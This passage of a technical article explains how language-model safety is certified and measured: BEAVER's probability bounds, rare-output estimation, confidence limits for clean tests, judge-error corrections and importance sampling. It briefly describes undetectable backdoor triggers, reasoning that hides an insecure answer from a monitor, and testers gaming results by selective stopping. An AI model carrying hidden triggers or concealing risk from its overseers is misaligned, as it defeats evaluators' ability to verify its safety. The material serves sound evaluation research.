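Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful texts they found that the model "cannot be certified for safety". This is right if failures must be impossible, but no model that samples from its full vocabulary can meet that standard, because it gives every text some probability. If the standard allows a small rate of failure, a bound of $10^{-19}$ is no reason to refuse a certificate. The harmful texts are useful under either standard, because they can reveal patterns that a developer can train the model against. In one experiment, the search found an odd token that was unlikely but regularly among the ten most probable, and producing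 it always led to failures. Random sampling would almost never have revealed this pattern.

### Upper bounds and the unexplored branches

Certifying safety requires an upper bound, and an upper bound has to account for all the probability that the search has not explored. Write $F$ for the total probability of the branches that have failed, $S$ for that of the complete outputs that have passed, and $U$ for everything else. The three add up to 1. In the worst case every unexplored output is a failure, and in the best case none is, so

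$$F\;\le\;p(x)\;\le\;F+U=1-S$$

The search begins with $U=1$, so the failure probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Each output the judge settles narrows this range.

*BEAVER* computes both limits. In its worked example, a toy model turns requests into computer commands. The user asks for a list of all files, and the judge fails any command that deletes files, changes permissions or opens the password file. Each run of the model gives the next-token probabilities for one unfinished text. After eight runs, the search has settled four outputs.

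| Output | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | pass |
| `ls` | 0.18 | pass |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | pass |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | fail |
| everything else | 0.33 | unexplored |

The failure probability is therefore between 9% and 42%. The search could have been improved by stopping as soon as a forbidden command appeared. The model begins its answer with `rm`, which deletes files, in 12% of cases and with `chmod`, which changes permissions, in 5%. Counting both as failures at the first token would have raised the lower limit to 17% and avoided three of the eight runs.

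*BEAVER* always extends the most probable unsettled text. It stops when every unsettled text has a probability below a chosen tolerance, and a proof shows that no search of the same kind can reach that tolerance in fewer runs. But the tolerance applies to each text separately. In the toy example it was 0.08, while the unsettled texts had a combined probability of 0.33.

Random sampling can produce sound bounds too, if the evaluator adds the exact probability of each new text to the total for passes or failures. But a sampler keeps drawing the same likely texts. In an earlier version of the toy example, ten samples took 34 runs of the model and produced only four different commands.

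### How tight the bounds are

The first version of *BEAVER*, from December 2025, tested whether a model wrote the correct formula for a mathematical word problem, revealed a real person's email address, or completed a program with insecure code. With at most 100 runs of the model per word problem, it proved that Qwen3-4B's average chance of a correct formula was between 34.3% and 35.6%. Sampling with the same limit gave bounds of 34.1% and 43.3%. For Qwen2.5-14B, BEAVER's search gave 39.5% to 43.9% and sampling gave 35.6% to 70.4%.

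These bounds are tight, but the correct formulas averaged only 12 tokens. The revised version replaced the word problems with toxic language and used 300 prompts for each property, most with added instructions that pushed the model to fail. It capped answers at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for code and toxic language. The classification is coarse. A prompt counts as risky if its failure probability is provably above 10%, safe if it is provably below 10%, and open if the bounds don't prove either.

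The email test was the easiest, because a model has few plausible addresses to choose from. Across five models, *BEAVER* needed an average of 15 to 26 runs per prompt, and the average gap between its two limits was at most 4.3 percentage points. It classified all 300 prompts for Qwen3-4B, 153 of them as risky.

The bounds were much wider for code, which can continue in many more ways. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on the insecure-code test as the tolerance falls.

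| Tolerance | Risky | Safe | Open | Average distance between limits | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 24 | 176 | 0.393 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 104 | 53 | 143 | 0.247 | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 108 | 93 | 99 | 0.153 | 6,126 |

Each tenfold cut in the tolerance takes about five times as many runs and reduces the distance by less than 40%. If this trend continued, reducing the average distance to 0.001 would take hundreds of billions of runs per prompt. To prove that failures are rarer than one in a million, the unexplored probability must also be below one in a million. On this evidence, no practical search of the full distribution will reach that level for open-ended text.

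### Narrower decoding settings

Developers can make the tree smaller with top-k or top-p truncation, which sets the probability of most tokens to zero and so removes whole branches. A low temperature concentrates the remaining probability on fewer texts. *BEAVER* repeated the insecure-code test on Qwen3-4B using the probabilities that a product with such settings would use.

| Decoding settings | Risky | Safe | Open | Average distance | Runs per prompt |
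|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| temperature 1, no truncation | 103 | 53 | 144 | 0.248 | 1,134 |
| temperature 0.5 | 98 | 148 | 54 | 0.042 | 531 |
| temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 | 189 | 9 | 0.011 | 305 |
| greedy | 85 | 215 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The settings in the third row are the most useful for certification. The product still varies its answers, but the evaluator can classify 291 of the 300 prompts with about 300 runs each. Most of the gain comes from prompts that move from open to safe. The number of risky prompts hardly changes, so these settings make the model easier to verify but not much safer. Under greedy decoding the tree has only one path, so the failure probability is exactly 0 or 1.

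The program also cuts branches for the untruncated row, because it can't keep 150,000 of them at every step. It keeps the 500 most probable tokens, or fewer if a smaller set already holds 99% of the probability, and counts everything it drops as possible failure. A proof about an untruncated model can use truncation as a shortcut in this way, as long as the upper bound includes the probability of every ignored branch.

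The running time looks manageable for short answers. With 32 prompts running at once, an insecure-code prompt took about 133 seconds on average and a toxic-language prompt 123 seconds. In the toxic-language test, 73% of the time went to the judge, a classifier that had to score every partial text.

*BEAVER* also compares its method with a new implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method on the first 50 prompts of two tests. On insecure code, their method proved 12 prompts risky for Qwen3-4B and 13 for Google's Gemma-3-12B, while *BEAVER* proved 19 and 18. Their method could not prove any prompt safe because it computes no upper bound. The comparison classifies prompts by whether they fail more than 10% of the time, but Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for far rarer failures. The results therefore don't show which search is better at finding a failure with a probability of one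 in a million.

### Long answers, reasoning and rounding

Output length is the main obstacle to using these bounds on chatbots. Even at a branching factor of 1.2, the range of possible outputs grows from the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely texts after 100 tokens to about $10^{79}$ after 1,000. The approach suits products with short, tightly limited outputs, such as a program that sorts applications into five categories or fills in one field of a form.

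If a judge's verdict of failure is final, a lower bound on the failure probability computed from the first 32 tokens also holds for longer answers, because an answer that has failed by token 32 is still a failure at token 500. The upper bound does not carry over, since an answer that has passed so far can fail later.

For models that reason before they answer, *BEAVER* samples chains of reasoning at random and computes sound bounds on the answer that follows each one. The bounds are proven for each sampled chain, but how often different chains occur is estimated statistically. The test used 50 chains for each of ten prompts. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of the ten insecure-code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so a bound computed after a single chain would be a poor guide to the prompt's overall risk.

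The same experiment tested whether the reasoning reveals the risk. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 reasoning chains contained draft code that passed the judge, but 80 of them were followed by a provably risky answer. In the cases that *BEAVER* inspects, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, which the answer then included, so an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong. The reasoning and the answer agreed much more often on toxic language, where only 9 of the 301 chains in which the model decided to refuse were followed by a provably risky answer.

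The proofs also assume that the computed probabilities are those of the deployed system. When *BEAVER* repeated a test with identical settings, 3 to 6 of the 300 classifications changed, because the rounding problem described in the previous section slightly altered the probabilities the server returned. Each bound therefore applies only to the probabilities returned in that run, and a careful certifier would either use batch-invariant kernels or leave a margin for rounding. The margin could be small for most prompts, but it is necessary for a prompt whose bound is very close to the 10% threshold.

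The proof also doesn't cover the judge's mistakes. The toxic-language judge is a neural network that scores text from 0 to 1, and the evaluator has to choose the score at which a text counts as toxic. In an earlier set of tests with 318 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B had 243 risky prompts at a threshold of 0.4 and 201 at 0.8, and both counts were correct for the threshold used.

### Estimating from the model's internals

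If exploring the tree takes too long, an evaluator could try to estimate the model's probability of failure from its internal activations, without having to find a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this idea at the Alignment Research Center. Wu and Hilton used greedy decoding, so the only randomness came from the input. They drew random inputs, such as strings of Python code or Spanish tokens, and estimated how often the model's top next token would be a particular rare token.

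The models were tiny by current standards, with one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could find the true probabilities by brute force, using about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input. They chose target tokens that were the model's top output for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost always miss the target token.

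One approach, called activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the activations or scores seen in ordinary runs and uses it to estimate how often the rare output would occur. The simplest version uses the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. If the gap follows a bell curve, its average and spread are enough to calculate how often it falls to zero. Suppose the target is 10 points behind on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The chance that the gap falls to zero is then about 3 in 10 million. With a standard deviation of 2.2, the chance is almost ten times higher. Small errors in the fit therefore cause large errors in the estimate, and the real gap may not follow a bell curve so far from its average.

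Their main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, makes a different assumption. Just before scoring the tokens, the model represents the input as a list of 512 numbers. The method splits each list into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every run. This turns $n$ runs into $n^2$ combined lists, so 65,536 runs could yield about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of these lists that would give the target token the highest score.

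This is valid if the two parts are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The parts are chosen to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square completely. When the parts depend on each other, the method counts combinations that the model would never produce, or misses some that it would produce often.

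The rival method, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution that favours the target token and then corrects for the change. Wu and Hilton found that it generally gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and that both did better than plain sampling. This is probably because importance sampling observes real inputs that produce the target, each with a known weight in the estimate, while extrapolation relies on an assumption about cases nobody has seen. The altered distributions were based on the model's gradients, which indicate how the target's score would change if an input token changed. In small models with simple random inputs, this was often enough to find inputs that produced the target.

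Two details of the scoring matter for safety. If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate, the penalty was

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7. Penalizing underestimates more heavily is sensible for dangerous outputs. However, before scoring, Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to fit a correction to each method's estimates. An evaluator of a real model wouldn't have those probabilities, and uncorrected estimates could be less accurate.

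Wu and Hilton still see a case for activation extrapolation. Importance sampling has to find failures, so it is likely to return zero when the inputs that cause them are too hard to find, and these may be the failures that a developer most needs to know about. Wu and Hilton also want to use the estimates in training, by adjusting a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this is much the same as adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. An estimate that doesn't depend on finding such inputs could also reduce failures that no search had found. The experiments show that such estimates can be somewhat informative for single tokens in very small models. They are neither upper nor lower bounds, so a certificate could not rely on them without separate evidence of their accuracy.

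### How hard the problem is in general

Theorems about neural networks partly explain why these methods struggle. Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks, whose units pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Deciding whether any input in an allowed range makes such a network produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. A verifier can quickly check a proposed example, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Each unit is either on (passing on its number) or off (giving zero), so a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, about $2\times10^{90}$, and in the worst case a verifier may have to consider a vast number of them.

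Language models contain more complicated operations than ReLU units, so there is no reason to expect the problem to be easier for them. *BEAVER* points out that standard verification tools analyse a single pass through a network, while a language model makes a separate pass for each token and samples at random between passes. The paper argues that those tools would either fail to run at the size of a language model or give bounds too loose to be informative.

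But NP-completeness is about the hardest cases, so the calculation can still be fast for a particular model and prompt. *BEAVER* settled most of the email prompts in about 20 runs. The exact probability is also computable in principle when output length is limited, because the tree is then finite and Rice's theorem and other undecidability results don't apply. *BEAVER* includes a proof that, with a length limit and no limit on computing time, its two bounds eventually meet at the exact probability. For Llama 3.2 3B and answers of 128 tokens, this could require searching $10^{654}$ leaves.

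Hard cases can also be deliberate. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can give some kinds of model a hidden trigger that no efficient test can detect. If a language model had such a trigger, sound bounds would still be correct for every prompt the evaluators tested, but the model would misbehave on other prompts that only the developer knew how to write.

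## What does a clean set of test results prove?

Exact calculation and sound bounds are practical only for short, narrow outputs, so evaluators of chatbots and agents usually run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose they draw 1,000 prompts at random from the prompt distribution and sample one answer to each, and the judge finds no failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass this test about 90% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. It only rules out failure rates high enough to make a clean result unlikely.

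### The bound for zero failures

If the runs are independent and each fails with probability $r$, the chance that all $n$ of them pass is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After n clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs the bound is therefore 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. At 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and at 99% it becomes 4.6. Medical statisticians have long used this rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic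 1983 warning that zero observed events do not show zero risk.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the 95% limit after $n$ clean runs is $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, which is almost the same as the bound above.

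Even a bound of one in a million may not be enough for a busy product, because a million requests at that rate have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be below about one in 20 million, and showing this would take about 58 million clean runs. This level of assurance therefore takes about 58 clean test runs for every request the product will serve.

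Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a clean result should change someone's mind. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a model's failure rate on such requests from 0.1% to 0.05%. The chance of a clean result is 59% at the old rate and 77% at the new one, so a clean result should raise a reader's belief in the claim from 50% to about 56%. If the developer instead claims a cut from 1% to 0.5%, the same result should raise it from 50% to 93%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can test claims about common failures but are far too small to test claims about rare, catastrophic ones.

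The same reasoning applies to red teams, the testers who try to make a model fail. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. But the percentages are invented, and a real red team would have to measure them on models already known to be safe or unsafe. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds provides no evidence when it fails.

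### When some runs fail

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to put error bars on language model evaluations at a time when most published scores had none. For a failure rate $\hat r$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat r\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}$$

With 40 failures in 1,000 runs, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. With no failures, it gives 0% plus or minus 0, which wrongly implies certainty.

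Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is much larger for rare failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, about 90% of 100-run tests produce no failures, and each of those gives an interval from zero to zero, which misses the true rate.

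The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues used for their sampling limits, avoids this problem. For $k$ failures in $n$ runs, its lower limit $\ell$ and upper limit $u$ solve

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\ell^i(1-\ell)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The upper limit is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more would occur that rarely. If $k=0$, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about $3.7/n$. This is higher than $3/n$ because the interval splits its 5% chance of error between two sides. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, as the table does.

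| Failures | Upper limit after 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 0.63% | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 1.05% | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 1.69% | 17.0 million |

A test with one failure can still show that the failure rate is low, but it needs over 50% more cases than a test with no failures. The confidence interval also widens quickly as the sample gets smaller. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6% with a two-sided interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. For Claude alone, they found 3 failures in 90 cases, a similar rate, but the interval ran from 0.7% to 9.4%.

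Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximate method, or a Bayesian interval, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. That is a good reason when researchers compare models. For a certificate, the extra width is acceptable because a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time if the runs are independent.

### More prompts or more samples per prompt

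An evaluator who can afford 1,000 answers could send 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. The choice matters because answers to the same prompt tend to fail together. With $m$ prompts and $k$ samples of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)=\frac{B}{m}+\frac{W}{mk}$$

where $B$ is the variance of the failure probability $p(x)$ between prompts and $W$ is the average of $p(x)(1-p(x))$, the variance within a prompt. Miller derives this split for evaluation scores in general. Extra samples reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both.

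Suppose that 1% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the failure rate is 0.5%. Then $B=0.01\times0.5^2-0.005^2=0.002475$ and $W=0.01\times0.5\times0.5=0.0025$. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 answers.

| Design | Standard error, percentage points | Chance of seeing no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 sample each | 0.22 | 0.7% |
| 100 prompts, 10 samples each | 0.52 | 37% |
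| 10 prompts, 100 samples each | 1.58 | 90% |

With 100 prompts, the test often contains none of the bad ones. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would then report an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, when the true rate is 0.5%. This would happen in 37% of such tests, although the procedure is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. It is safer to count prompts instead of answers, and 100 clean prompts give a limit of 3%. Angell and colleagues drew more than 3 million answers from each of their models, but those answers came from only 313 prompts, so they count as at most 313 independent draws for a claim about harmful requests in general.

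Repeated sampling can still be the better use of money when prompts are expensive, for example because experts have to write them. If each prompt costs $c_x$ to prepare and each answer costs $c_y$ to generate and judge, the most efficient number of samples per prompt is

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{W\,c_x}{B\,c_y}}$$

In the example, $W$ and $B$ are almost equal, so if a prompt costs 100 times as much as an answer, the evaluator should sample about ten answers to each prompt.

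Claims about particular prompts also require repeated sampling. The company from the earlier example sends a model the same 200 instructions every night, so it doesn't need to generalise to other prompts. To show with 95% confidence that one instruction fails less than 0.1% of the time, it needs 3,000 clean samples of that instruction. If it wants the same confidence that the limit holds for all 200 at once, it can divide the 5% chance of error by 200, which raises the requirement to about 8,300 clean samples each, or 1.7 million in total.

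Developers who worry about attackers resending a prompt also need to know each prompt's probability of failure. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each prompt, using different seeds and temperatures, and recorded whether most of them were refusals. A single answer matched the majority 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time. Three samples may therefore be enough to learn how a model usually responds, but a prompt with a 10% chance of failing on each try will pass a three-sample test 73% of the time.

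Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent, unless evaluators want to study the model at the lower temperature. In his example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the score on a single answer has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from random sampling. At temperature 0, the variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from differences between questions, so sampling more answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

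### Related prompts and selective testing

Different prompts can also be too similar to count separately. Test writers often produce many versions of one scenario, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others. Miller measured the effect in two public tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once he grouped related questions, as if the test had about a ninth as many independent questions. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large.

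Miller's correction requires an estimate of how correlated results are within a group, which cannot be calculated from a test without failures because every result is the same. The evaluator can instead count each group as one result. If 1,000 clean prompts consist of 50 independently chosen scenarios, each worded 20 ways, the safe count is 50, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 5.8%. This limit may be too pessimistic, but the evaluator cannot tell from the clean results.

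*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, follows this practice when it tests its own evaluator for false alarms. It found none in 20 independent components and reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Splitting the components by operating condition gave 54 units and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive only. It had also set 20% as the highest acceptable limit before the test.

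Fixing the rules in advance matters because evaluators can produce a clean result by choosing when to stop. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 0.3%. A single test of 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. But a tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually reach 1,000 clean runs, after about 6,400 runs on average. Similarly, a developer who runs ten separate tests and publishes the best one has a 40% chance of getting a clean result. An honest report would include all the runs, or at least divide the 5% chance of error by ten, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate after one clean test from 0.30% to 0.53%.

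Retesting after a repair has a similar problem. If the developer trains the model on the prompts it failed and it then passes them, the new result shows only that the training worked on those prompts. A new bound for the repaired model requires new prompts, drawn from the same distribution, that nobody used in the repair. Even then, the bound applies only to that distribution, and real users may send different requests.

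### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All the counts so far assume that the judge is right. Suppose that it catches a share $s$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable answers. The share of answers it flags, $q$, and the true failure rate are then related by

$$q=s\,r+f(1-r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tests in which one language model judges another's answers.

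If the judge misses 10% of failures and never raises a false alarm, the formula becomes $r=q/0.9$. A judge that flags 18 answers in 1,000 has probably missed two, so the corrected rate is 2%. If it flags none in 1,000, the limit rises from 0.30% to 0.33%.

That calculation treats the 10% as known, but evaluators have to estimate it from human-labelled answers. To be 95% confident in the final result, the evaluator can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the miss rate and 2.5% for the clean test. If the judge missed 10 of 100 labelled failures, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit of 17.6% on its true miss rate. The clean test gives a limit of 0.37% on the share of answers that the judge would flag. Dividing by 0.824 (1 − 0.176) gives 0.45%, so accounting for the judge's errors raises the original limit of 0.30% by half.

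False alarms cause more trouble when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, about 1.1% of answers get a flag, and almost all the flags are wrong. The correction has to subtract the false-alarm rate, but an estimate of that rate from 1,000 labelled harmless answers has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, about three times the true failure rate. Having people check every flagged answer is usually better, and in a test of 1,000 answers they would need to read only about 11. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the judge missed.

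Lee and colleagues calculate intervals that include the uncertainty from both the test and the labelled set, and shorten them by choosing how many labelled answers of each kind to collect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with a weak judge. If a judge flags 60% of failures and 50% of acceptable answers, the denominator is 0.1, so the formula multiplies any error in $q$ by ten. The correction also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the test as on the labelled answers. A judge that catches 90% of blatant failures may catch far fewer subtle ones, and a better-trained model's failures may be mostly subtle.

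### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. The standard for the most critical systems on civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this standard is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

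If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the 95% upper confidence limit on $\lambda$ after $t$ failure-free hours is about $3/t$. Showing by testing alone that the rate is at most $10^{-9}$ per hour therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) use a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. They calculate that 10,000 copies of a system that meets it, tested at once, would run for 114 years on average before the first failure.

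Repairing each fault that testing reveals doesn't remove the difficulty, because faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times.

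Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because evaluators can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for events to happen in real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to meet their requirement, while one that receives a single input an hour needs 31.7 years. A hundred machines could complete those 31.7 years of testing in about four months. Enough testing could therefore be feasible for an AI system that makes a few short decisions a day, but not for a chatbot that answers millions of people.

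In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made much larger tests possible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the "oracle" (their word for the judge) are completely trustworthy. If a judge cannot recognize one kind of failure, a billion clean results are no better evidence that this kind is absent than a thousand are.

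### Can evidence about the design replace testing?

Engineers don't normally judge a bridge only by how many lorries have crossed it. They also know how its builders designed it and how similar bridges have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the earlier evidence is worth $b$ clean hours. After a further $t_0$ clean hours of testing, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours and the 95% limit on the failure rate are

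$$P(\text{no failure for }t\text{ hours})=\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t},\qquad \lambda_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{b+t_0}$$

With no earlier evidence, $b$ is zero, and the system has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. With strong earlier evidence, a short test could be enough. But for 1,000 clean hours of testing to support a limit of one failure in a million hours, the earlier evidence must be equivalent to almost 3 million clean hours. The test then adds very little, and the claim depends on whatever justified the value of $b$.

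Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone can justify such a large value for complex software. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that the next one will succeed is 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance that the next system will miss the required reliability, which is far too high to support a claim about billionths. They accept that some complex systems have turned out to be extremely reliable, such as American telephone switches with less than three minutes of downtime a year, but engineers knew this only after long use. Proofs also help, but a proof may contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description that may not match the real system.

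Backup systems would make it easier to show that a system is reliable if they failed independently, but separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. If three programs vote on each answer and each fails independently once in a million runs, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

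When a developer puts a safety filter behind a language model, the rate at which harmful answers reach users depends on how well the filter catches that particular model's harmful answers. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000 in tests, multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. But if the filter misses 10% of the harmful answers that this model produces, the true rate is one in 10,000.

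The case for a large $b$ is weaker still for trained models. Engineers can review the program that runs a language model, but the model's behaviour comes mainly from billions of weights that no person chose individually. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs and small changes to systems with a good record. In a language model, further training can alter every weight, including those behind behaviour the developer did not mean to change. A predecessor's clean record is still evidence about its successor, but no accepted method exists for calculating how strong that evidence is. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software.

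Their 1993 paper recommends designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under draft British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that required a lower risk needed separate safety mechanisms.

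## How are failures too rare to sample measured?

Counting failures requires sampling many answers, even for a single prompt, if the model rarely fails on it. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is a failure. A test of 500 answers can't estimate this rate accurately, because it will contain no failures about 95% of the time, and even a single failure would give an estimate of 1 in 500, which is 20 times the true value.

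If $p$ is the failure probability and $n$ the number of answers, the standard error of the estimate, as a share of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating a failure probability $p$ with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which means a million answers when $p$ is 1 in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 100 billion answers for a probability of one in a billion. Evaluators can reduce the number of answers needed by making failures more common in the test and then correcting the estimate for the change, as physicists and engineers do when they study rare events.

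### Sampling from an altered model

Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to a model's inputs, but it also works for outputs. The evaluator draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then reweights them to recover the original model's failure rate. Write $Q(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the altered model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Multiplying and dividing each term of the original sum by $Q$ changes nothing:

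$$p(x)=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,J(y)=\sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\,J(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's answers, in which each failure counts for its weight $w(y)=P(y\mid x)/Q(y\mid x)$. With $n$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the altered model, the estimate is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(y_i)\,J(y_i)$$

Suppose the original model can fail on a prompt only by writing text A, with probability 0.00008, or text B, with probability 0.00002. The altered model writes A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, so every failure has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers will be failures, and 250 × 0.0002 / 500 gives the correct failure probability of 0.0001. The standard error is 4.5% of that value. Plain sampling would need five million answers to be as precise.

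The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. How far a single estimate may be from that average depends on the weights, and each weight is a product with one factor per token:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{Q(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

If the original model were 10% more likely than the altered one to choose each token of a 100-token answer, the weight of that answer would be about 13,800. One such answer would outweigh all the others in the test, so the altered model has to fail often while still writing much like the original.

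### Building the altered model

Angell and colleagues could test such a method against the 10,000 ordinary answers they already had from each of their five models to each of the 313 harmful requests. For Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 16.6% under greedy decoding to 99.5% under repeated sampling. For Olmo-3-7B, which failed least, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

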